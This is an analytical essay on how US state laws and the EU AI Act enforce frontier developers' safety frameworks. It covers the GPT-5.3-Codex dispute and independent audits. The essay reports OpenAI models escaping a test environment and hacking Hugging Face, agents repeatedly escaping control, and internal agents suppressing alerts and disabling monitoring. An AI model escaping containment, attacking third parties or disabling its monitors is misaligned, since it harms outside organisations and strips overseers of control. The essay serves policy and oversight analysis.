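In California, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. In November 2026, the Attorney General sued OpenAI after its models attacked another company. The lawsuit relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so no court has yet had to decide what it means to break a framework.

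### Penalties under the state laws

SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or submit a document that the Act requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is, and the enacted text caps it at $1 million per violation. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that penalties could run into millions of dollars, but a company would have to commit several violations to owe that much.

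The Act does not explain how to count violations. Suppose a company's framework promises a weekly check of the system that monitors its internal models, and staff skip 12 checks. A prosecutor could argue for 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million. The company would reply that it committed one violation and owes at most $1 million. Either sum is small for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

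No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make one about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. These bans do not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

This exception applies only to statements. If an executive announces that the company followed its framework, relying on test records that an employee secretly faked, the announcement may be lawful. But the company still failed to run the tests it promised, and the Act contains no good-faith defence for that. Similarly, if a company reasonably misreads its own framework, that could excuse its public claim of compliance but not the breach.

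Since private citizens and rival companies cannot sue for these penalties, enforcement depends on the priorities and skills of the Attorney General's office. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that, after SB 53 passed, Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Company employees may also help the office, because SB 53 protects those who work on serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a violation.

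From January 2027, a large frontier developer in New York will risk a penalty of as much as $1 million the first time it breaks the law, and as much as $3 million each time after that. From 2028, an enforcer in Illinois could start with the deviations listed in a developer's annual audit report, whereas California's Attorney General has to discover any deviations.

### The European Commission's powers

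The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model for the evaluation. The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

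The Act does not list a provider's violation of its own framework as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that the provider infringed the Act itself, for example by failing to mitigate a systemic risk. If the provider had signed the Code, violating its framework would be evidence of that failure but not proof, since a company could miss a test its framework required and still manage the risk adequately by other means. When setting the size of a fine, the Commission must also take account of commitments the provider made under the Code.

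The AI Office's formal requests for information in August are the clearest use of these powers so far. A fine would take longer, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the provider can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review the decision.

### Why a vague promise is safer

Suppose one company promises in its framework that a human will review every serious alert about an internal model within 24 hours, and another promises to review them "promptly". Each receives 10,000 of these alerts in a year and reviews 50 of them after 30 hours. The first company has broken its framework 50 times, and anyone with the logs can prove it, while the second has a good argument that 30 hours is prompt.

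The two companies behaved identically, but the one with the more useful framework has more legal risk. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to delete the 24-hour figure from the framework. Staff could still follow a 24-hour target in an internal manual, and missing it would not by itself breach SB 53.

Developers also have reasons to write specific frameworks. Vague risk tiers could breach the Code, and a vague framework might not satisfy New York's "in detail" wording. A company may also want customers and governments to trust its promises, which they have little reason to do if nobody can check them.

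The evidence that developers have responded to the incentive is circumstantial. xAI's June 2026 framework dropped the two numerical limits it had published six months earlier. OpenAI's May framework, which it wrote for regulators, covers internal models only "in some cases". Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's compliance document to be less comprehensive than its voluntary policy, as one would expect if fear of penalties makes companies cautious.

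There are other explanations for each of these. xAI was adopting the Code's vocabulary at the time and may have given the AI Office a fuller text. A compliance document can also be shorter because its purpose is narrower. Anthropic removed its sixfold safety buffer in 2024, when no law penalized missing it, so companies have reasons to drop precise promises even without the threat of penalties. And OpenAI kept its biology thresholds almost unchanged in the document it wrote for regulators.

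Drafts would be better evidence. If a company's safety team had written a number and its lawyers had replaced it with "appropriate", the cause would be fairly clear. A regulator with the power to demand documents could look for such changes, but outsiders rarely see them.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

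OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model deserved one. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: professional hacking challenges, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for a High rating, but not proof that a model deserved one. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all, completing 80% of the network scenarios compared with 53% for its predecessor. The model solved nothing on a harder test that required planning attacks in several stages, run by the outside security lab Irregular.

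For a model rated High in cyber capability, the framework called for stronger security, safeguards against misuse, and help for people defending other systems. It also called for safeguards against misalignment when the company used the model heavily in-house. These misalignment safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required, and so had violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

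| Point in dispute | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the misalignment safeguards | A High cyber rating | A High cyber rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Whether the model had long-range autonomy | OpenAI could not show that it lacked it, since an earlier model already led benchmarks of autonomous work | Proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts indicated that it did not |
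| When OpenAI should have clarified the wording | Before the release | In a note published with the release, and in future versions of the framework |

OpenAI's account suggests that it would have struggled to show compliance if the safeguards did apply. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the system examined activity only after it had happened. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. So the outcome probably depended on whether the clause applied.

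OpenAI's reading makes sense as a policy. It requires a model to have both hacking ability and the ability to follow a plan over a long period before expensive safeguards apply. A model that could break into a server but lost track of its plan after an hour would have difficulty copying itself out of the company or sabotaging a research project over several weeks.

However, OpenAI had to show that its framework contained this policy, not just that the policy was sensible. The company conceded that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High model needed the safeguards for internal use, whatever its autonomy, which is how the Midas Project read it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be calling them ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan.

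OpenAI also had no good way to measure the condition it relied on. It acknowledged that it lacked robust tests and a threshold for long-range autonomy, and had used substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model completes by typing computer commands. Without a threshold, "no long-range autonomy" could mean the model fails after an hour, a day or a month.

The same document also contained some contrary evidence. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model reach new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. These observations don't prove that the model could carry out a long plan against its developer's wishes, but they make that possibility harder to rule out.

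OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities, which is harder to defend than its interpretation. It assumed the model had the cybersecurity ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked the autonomy ability because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. If OpenAI had used the cybersecurity standard for both, the model might have needed the safeguards even under OpenAI's own interpretation.

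An auditor would want to know when OpenAI first adopted its reading. Past practice could not show this, since no earlier model had received a High cyber rating. If the autonomy condition appeared in the minutes of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group from December 2025, that would support the company's claim about what it had always meant. If the condition first appeared in the week of the release, after staff had noticed that the safeguards weren't ready, the auditor should be much more sceptical. OpenAI wrote only that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous.

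It is also uncertain whether the promise is legally binding. Nolan described the framework's commitments as legally binding under SB 53, but in a later article in July, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Since May, a separate OpenAI document has served as the company's framework under the Act. In the reported exchange, OpenAI disputed the clause's meaning but did not dispute that the law required the company to follow it.

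California has not announced a finding on the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a company writes a plan of its choice, changes it when necessary, and does not violate it or lie about it.

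### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Within days, outside experts argued that the models had crossed the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) describes two ways for a model to count as "Critical". The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

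Johnston said that on a plain reading the models had probably met the definition. Calvin thought the same of the unreleased model and asked whether OpenAI disputed it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

Johnston also pointed out that the definition's reference to flaws "of all severity levels" weakened the case, because it was unclear whether the flaws in this incident were serious enough. One successful attack is also weak evidence of whether a model could defeat many well-defended systems. The other route to Critical fits the incident better because it requires only one target, but an auditor would still have to decide whether that target was well defended and whether the strategy was new. The framework would need to define those terms to give a clear answer.

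OpenAI did not answer the question directly. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and said the company was reviewing it with external advisers and would publish a technical report. In September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, which showed that the threshold was usable. But Astra was a different model, and its rating did not settle whether the models involved in July had already met the threshold.

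The answer mattered because OpenAI had pledged to halt development of a Critical model until "we have specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". This pledge can be read in at least two ways. It could require OpenAI to implement particular safeguards before continuing development, which is how Calvin described it. Or it might only require OpenAI to specify them, in which case the company could resume work as soon as it had written the standards down.

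A company could finish a document in two weeks, but building and testing defences against such a capable model might take months. An auditor could not judge whether any pause was long enough without knowing which of these tasks OpenAI had promised to complete.

The incident also reopened the February dispute, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to satisfy the condition of long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet. OpenAI's February defence would therefore be much weaker for the models involved in July. OpenAI may still have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex, because a later and more capable model can have an ability that an earlier one lacked.

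### Why the incident fell outside SB 53's reporting rule

California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Act's definition of a critical safety incident suggests two likely reasons. First, a loss of control is reportable only if it injures someone, and the reported harm was to computer systems and data. Second, although the Act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a cause of catastrophic risk, the damage was far below the required scale.

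The definition's provision on deception comes closest to applying. It excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but one could argue that these models were being tested for hacking ability instead. A prosecutor would still need to show that the models deceived OpenAI itself, since getting past a technical barrier does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

The EU Code has a lower threshold for reporting. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, normally within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

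Senator Wiener responded that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, and proposals for tougher rules followed. SB 53 was still relevant to the incident, because the duty to comply with a framework applies regardless of how much harm results. If OpenAI promised particular controls on internal testing in its legal framework and did not apply them, it broke the Act even if the escape injured nobody. It also broke the Act if it made a materially false statement about those controls.

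However, because OpenAI's May framework covers only some internal models, a prosecutor would first have to prove that it covered these.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. They first argued that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

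Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. The subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) added that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

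On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes these main allegations:

- OpenAI developed and tested models that it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring.
- It assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, when in fact it missed or ignored signs that they had escaped.
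- It "failed to comply with its own internal policies".
- It obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap could mean that OpenAI hid serious incidents, or that it used a broader definition with the state than with the public. A court would need to see the list of incidents to decide which. Another detail bears on the February dispute. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta noted OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts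 and disable monitoring.

OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a way to identify when agents act against its instructions. The court has yet to test either side's claims.

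The lawsuit does not appear to include a claim under SB 53. Its caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and Vinyas's summary of the whole complaint (*Vinyas's Shortform*, 2026) lists no other legal basis. The state could still bring an SB 53 claim later.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state:

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
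| What the state must prove | A breach of the Act or of the company's legal framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
| Promises it can rely on | Those in the legal framework, plus statements about catastrophic risk | Any public statement likely to mislead people |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation by each defendant |
| Other remedies in this case | None sought | Court orders to change practices, repayment of money, and surrender of profits |

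The lower penalty is less of a drawback because the state can count many violations. Two defendants with 200 violations each would owe as much as the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The court orders may matter more than the penalties, since they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. Vinyas found the orders that California wants rather underspecified. Some other states have asked for more concrete orders, such as a halt to new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

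The Unfair Competition Law also makes it less important which of a company's documents is its legal framework. If OpenAI told the public that it followed its voluntary Preparedness Framework but did not, the state could argue that the statement was deceptive without showing that SB 53 had made the framework binding. A company could therefore face legal claims over its more ambitious promises even if it made them only in a voluntary policy. This may protect the public, but it also gives lawyers a reason to make voluntary policies vague.

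### Whose reading of a framework should count

OpenAI defended its February release by explaining what it had meant in its framework. If such an explanation were a sufficient defense, a developer could escape almost any commitment by announcing an unstated condition after the fact. SB 53 does not specify how courts should interpret a framework, and several existing legal principles could apply.

When a contract is ambiguous and other methods of interpretation fail, courts usually read it against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies because the developer chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, and vague drafting would protect companies much less than it now seems to.

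A developer facing a penalty could answer that the law should give people fair notice of what they must do before punishing them. This principle usually helps defendants when a legislature wrote the unclear rule, but it is less persuasive when the defendant wrote it. Courts may still hesitate to fine a company for violating one reading of a sentence that reasonable people understood in two ways.

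Under the Unfair Competition Law's ban on fraudulent practices, courts ask whether a statement is likely to deceive members of the public, so a company's undisclosed interpretation of its own statement would matter little. This test suits a published framework, which exists so that outsiders can know what the developer will do.

An auditor cannot wait for courts to choose among these approaches. It is probably fairest to apply the text's ordinary meaning on the day of the release, and to accept a narrower meaning only if earlier records show that staff were already using it. If two meanings remain plausible, the auditor should report the result under both. For GPT-5.3-Codex, such a report might have found a probable breach under the broader meaning. Under the narrower one, it might have found that nobody could verify compliance, because OpenAI had not defined long-range autonomy precisely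 enough to test it.

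## Audits and external evaluations under these laws

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California's legislature cut a similar requirement from SB 53, and New York's law has none. The EU Code normally requires outsiders to test a new model, but it lets each signatory assess its own adherence to its framework.

### How the Illinois audit works

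In the Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text of the Act, the duty under section 10(d) begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The developer chooses its auditor, and the Act creates no licence for auditors or list of approved firms. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring AI specialists. A small group of AI researchers would already have the expertise, but would need to show it could carry out an audit.

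Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make any payment depend on the result, so it could not withhold half the fee until the auditor reported compliance. It can still hire a different firm the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the client a reason to be lenient. The Act does not define "financial interest." A strict reading would disqualify an accounting firm that earns commission by selling the developer's models to its other clients, while a looser one would exclude only firms that own part of the developer.

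The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. The access clause mentions only "materials", not interviews with staff or tests of models. An auditor may want to ask an executive who signed a release approval what evidence they had read, so it would be wise to put a right to interviews in the contract.

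The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for them and any recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to implement the rules and given them enough power;
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
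- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions as in the public copy. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during investigations.

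According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, a developer that fails to have the audit done risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The Act does not make any release depend on the audit, so a company could release a new model the day after receiving a damning report, if the release itself complied with the law.

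### What the auditor has to check

The audit covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as an audit of the framework requirements, and Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of the Act's obligations in general, but the text supports a scope between the two. Besides the framework, section 10 covers transparency reports, redactions and misleading statements. The rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor therefore need not check whether the developer reported an incident within the 72 hours that Illinois allows, but must check whether it followed the incident procedure in its own framework.

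Because section 10 also requires compliance with the framework, the auditor has to check both the legislature's rules and the developer's promises.

| What section 10 requires | Who decides the details | A deviation the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| A framework that covers ten subjects | The legislature | The framework omits internal use |
| Compliance with the framework | The developer | Staff skipped a biology test that the framework promised |
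| Publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The legislature | The developer took 45 days |
| Machine-readable summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The legislature | The summary leaves out the test results |
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | The legislature, though the developer chooses what to claim | The company announced that outsiders had tested a model when nobody had |
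| Only necessary redactions | The legislature, though the developer makes the first judgement | The developer hid an embarrassing result as a "trade secret" |

The last requirement gives Illinois an outside check that California lacks, because an auditor who can read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a framework can tell whether a redaction protects a secret or only spares the company criticism.

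### Whether the auditor can judge adequacy

The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether a framework would keep risk acceptably low. Even the recommendations it calls for concern the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit when the governor signed it. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Wisor said that a company could do everything in its framework, have an evaluator confirm it, and still release something risky. As the next step, Wisor wants outsiders to judge models' risks and whether they are ready for release.

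Cooley expects more from these audits, including evidence of whether safeguards work. The Act doesn't require that evidence in every case, but an auditor would need it when a framework promises that safeguards will be effective. An auditor can verify a promise that a safety team will choose safeguards by checking that the team chose some, but if the framework promises safeguards that block at least 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, the auditor has to find out whether they do.

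The ban on misleading statements could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards have made the risk of a biological attack "negligible", while its own tests show that users can easily get around them. The auditor would have to form a view of the risk to decide whether the announcement was materially misleading. The good-faith exception would protect the developer if it had reasonable grounds for its claim.

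Assessing internal controls also requires the auditor to do more than check whether the company kept its promises. For example, if the head of safety cannot delay a release, the auditor could report that the company has not empowered the person responsible for its framework. The auditor would be criticizing how the company ensures compliance, not where it set its thresholds.

The Act does not prevent an auditor from adding that a threshold looks far too high, but the developer has no duty to pay for that opinion, and its contract with the auditor might exclude it.

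### What counts as substantial compliance

The Act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material deviations". Counting broken promises would be a poor way to judge compliance. A company that kept 39 of 40 promises would score 97.5%, even if the one it broke was to test, before release, whether its most capable model could help with biological weapons.

A better standard would be whether a deviation could have changed a safety decision or concealed a danger. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Under this standard, the delay would probably be immaterial unless the company had released a model during those three days. Skipping the tests would be material. An auditor and developer should agree on examples like these before the audit starts, because afterwards both will know which answer would help the company.

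The Act lists the overall conclusion and the material deviations separately, so an auditor could report that a developer substantially complied and still describe a serious lapse. Readers who see only the conclusion could miss the lapse, and the developer writes the high-level summary.

The standard for penalties is stricter because it omits the word "substantially". In the version of the bill that reached the second chamber, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer faces a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A favourable audit would therefore not protect a company from a lawsuit over a broken promise. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, the right to keep some communications with lawyers confidential. Privilege could matter in a dispute like the one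 over GPT-5.3-Codex, where an auditor would want to know when the company first adopted its reading of a clause. If the only early record were a lawyer's memo, the company might withhold it.

### Auditing standards for AI safety

The Act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the rules accountants follow when auditing financial statements. Much of what these rules cover, including independence, planning, evidence and record-keeping, would carry over to AI audits.

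For example, a promise to review every serious alert within 24 hours would be easy to audit. The auditor could draw a random sample of 200 alerts from the year and compare when each was raised with when it was reviewed. That requires ordinary audit skills and almost no knowledge of AI.

Accounting rules help much less if the framework promises "rigorous" biology testing. The auditor would need to determine whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, and accountants have no standard for that. While the bill was in the legislature, Ninia Linero, representing the technology trade group TechNet, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications.

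Few standards exist, as Linero said, but some of the subjectivity comes from the developers, who choose whether to promise "rigorous" testing or a specific test with a set pass mark. A company worried about an auditor's subjective judgement can reduce it by writing a more precise framework, though this increases its legal risk.

The security restrictions could also conflict with the standards. Accountants must normally keep records detailed enough for another experienced auditor to understand what they did and why, which would be impossible under a total ban on notes. The Act exempts auditors' "work papers" and "notes" from public records requests if the state obtains them, so the legislature apparently expected auditors to keep some. A sensible compromise would let auditors write full notes on a secure computer that stays in the developer's offices.

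### The first audit

Illinois's framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have no earlier period of legally required compliance to review. It could check whether the framework covers the ten subjects and whether the promised committees exist, but it could not yet tell whether the committees do their job.

Accountants issue two types of report on the security of companies that handle other firms' data. One covers the design of a company's controls on a particular date, and the other covers how well the controls worked over several months. Under the Illinois Act, the audit covers whether the developer "has" complied, which fits the second type better. An audit covering all of 2028 would become public in early 2029 at the earliest.

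The Act sets a date for retaining an auditor but none for finishing the report, and the 30-day publication deadline starts only when the developer receives the report. A slow audit could therefore keep the first findings from the public for well over a year. The state could argue that a duty to retain an auditor "annually" implies finishing each audit before the next begins.

Some of the evidence for audits will date from before 2028. According to Wilson Sonsini, most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so an auditor could examine transparency reports and public statements from that year. Developers will also have records of how they followed their frameworks under California's law and, from 2027, New York's. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the legal duty begins, which would let a company find and fix weaknesses before it has to publish them.

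Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement might make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a legal challenge from the federal government than other states' AI safety laws.

### The audit California deleted

The Assembly committee added annual audits to SB 53 in July 2025 to carry out the recommendation for third-party assessments from Governor Newsom's working group. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the group's view that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential" for aligning commercial incentives with public welfare. The committee's audits were narrower than an independent risk assessment, which would examine how dangerous a model is. The auditor would have checked only whether a developer had followed its own protocol.

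The deleted clause, which CalMatters summarises in its record of the bill, differed from the Illinois audit in several ways:

| | California's deleted clause | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2030 | 2028 |
| Criteria | The developer's own protocol | Section 10, including the developer's framework |
| Conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied, and any substantial noncompliance in the past year | Whether it substantially complied, any material deviations, and an assessment of internal controls |
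| Report to the state | A summary from the auditor | A redacted report from the developer |
| Public access | Summary exempt from public records requests | Summary and redacted report on the developer's website |

California's version had one clear advantage over the Illinois law, which lets the developer control what the state receives. California's auditor would have sent its summary directly to the Attorney General, and the summary would have had to present the outcome fairly "in all material respects". But the Illinois audit starts sooner, covers more and produces a document the public can read.

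The Assembly committee's September analysis lists the removal of the audit first among the changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. It does not identify which opponents objected to the audit or why. The bill's successive texts show that legislators removed this check on compliance while the bill still required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", and loosened the requirements for the document later.

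Nobody involved appears to have explained the decision publicly. Senator Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*) that the bill's changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Four days after the bill passed, Wiener could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked for the reasons and who had edited individual lines, a spokesperson answered that the office was "unable" to say.

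### Does New York require an audit?

Published accounts conflict on whether New York's RAISE Act requires audits, and how often. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual independent audit with a published report. Dougherty reports that the law requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. MultiState and Cooley state that it requires none.

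MultiState and Cooley are right. Neither the version that the governor signed in December 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), nor the text that replaced it in March 2026 requires audits. The confusion probably comes from the original bill, which, according to MultiState, would have required developers to retain outside auditors and send annual reports to the Attorney General.

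Some legislators want to bring back the idea of a required audit. A 2026 bill published by the New York State Senate would require a large frontier developer to engage a "third party verifier" every year to report on whether the developer had complied with its framework. The state's new AI office probably could not impose such an audit by regulation. The current law, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the office consider further "reporting or publication requirements", and an audit goes beyond those.

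### What the EU Code requires instead

For each systemic risk, the Code normally requires a signatory to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to the signatory's own tests, but it has no equivalent of the Illinois audit. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test questions without their permission.

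There are two exceptions. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also proceed without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find anyone qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

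The size of the safety margin could determine a model's risk tier. Suppose a model scores 48% on a biology test and the company's second tier starts at 60%. The company's usual margin of ten points raises the score to 58%, which keeps the model in the first tier. If the company widens the margin to 15 points because of the lack of outside testing, the adjusted score is 63% and the model needs second-tier safeguards. Widening the margin by only one point would keep the model in the first tier.

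The Code also provides for outsiders to review a company's security. A security reviewer might try to steal a model's weights, and an external evaluator might try to get around the model's refusals. Neither test would normally show whether the board had followed the company's procedure for approving a release.

Under the Code, each signatory is mainly responsible for checking its own framework. Its yearly assessment covers both whether the framework is adequate and whether the signatory follows it, and its head of internal audit or a similar officer may be responsible for assurance. Illinois, by contrast, has an outside party check only whether the developer follows its framework.

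The two systems could support each other. If a signatory uses the same framework in Illinois, the materials reasonably necessary for the audit would include the company's record of its own failures to follow the framework. The auditor could then look for failures the company had missed.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Companies and journalists sometimes describe any outside involvement as an audit, but testing a model and auditing a company answer different questions.

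| | Testing a model | Auditing a company |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What can the model do, and can people get around its safeguards? | Did the company do what the law and its framework require? |
| Main evidence | The model's answers and actions | Test logs, minutes, approvals and interviews |
| A typical finding | The model helps novices plan a dangerous procedure | Executives approved the release before the test results arrived |
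| What it could miss | Executives never read the results | The test was too easy to reveal the danger |

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex shows why external evaluations and audits cannot replace each other. The security lab Irregular's tests provided useful evidence about the model's hacking ability, but none about whether OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards or whether staff had put them in place. An auditor could have investigated both questions by reading the company's records, but would have learned little from them about how well the model could hack.

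A developer's safety framework can connect audits with external evaluations. If the developer commits in its framework to outside testing before every release, the auditor checks that the testing took place, that the testers had the promised access, and that senior staff considered the findings. The auditor does not have to repeat the tests.

### Proposed methods and early reviews

Researchers had begun working out how to do such audits before Illinois passed its law. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party assess whether a company is following its framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also identify drawbacks, including the expense, possible damage to the company's reputation and the risk of leaking sensitive information.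 They think practices from other industries could partly reduce these drawbacks.

Their paper covers who should do the review, what information the reviewer should see, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, how the findings should affect development and release, and when to do the review. For each, it offers a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so that a company can start small. The Illinois Act specifies who may do the review and what the company must publish. It leaves the method of assessing compliance largely to the auditor and gives the findings no direct effect on releases.

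Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose broader audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify a company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. This evaluation would be much closer to an adequacy assessment, provided that the standards exist. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more documents cannot replace such audits, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

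They also define four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest covers particular systems over a limited time. The highest involves continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A yearly Illinois audit would probably rank near the bottom, especially if the developer selected the documents and restricted note-taking. Stating the level in the published report would help readers distinguish a paperwork review from an investigation.

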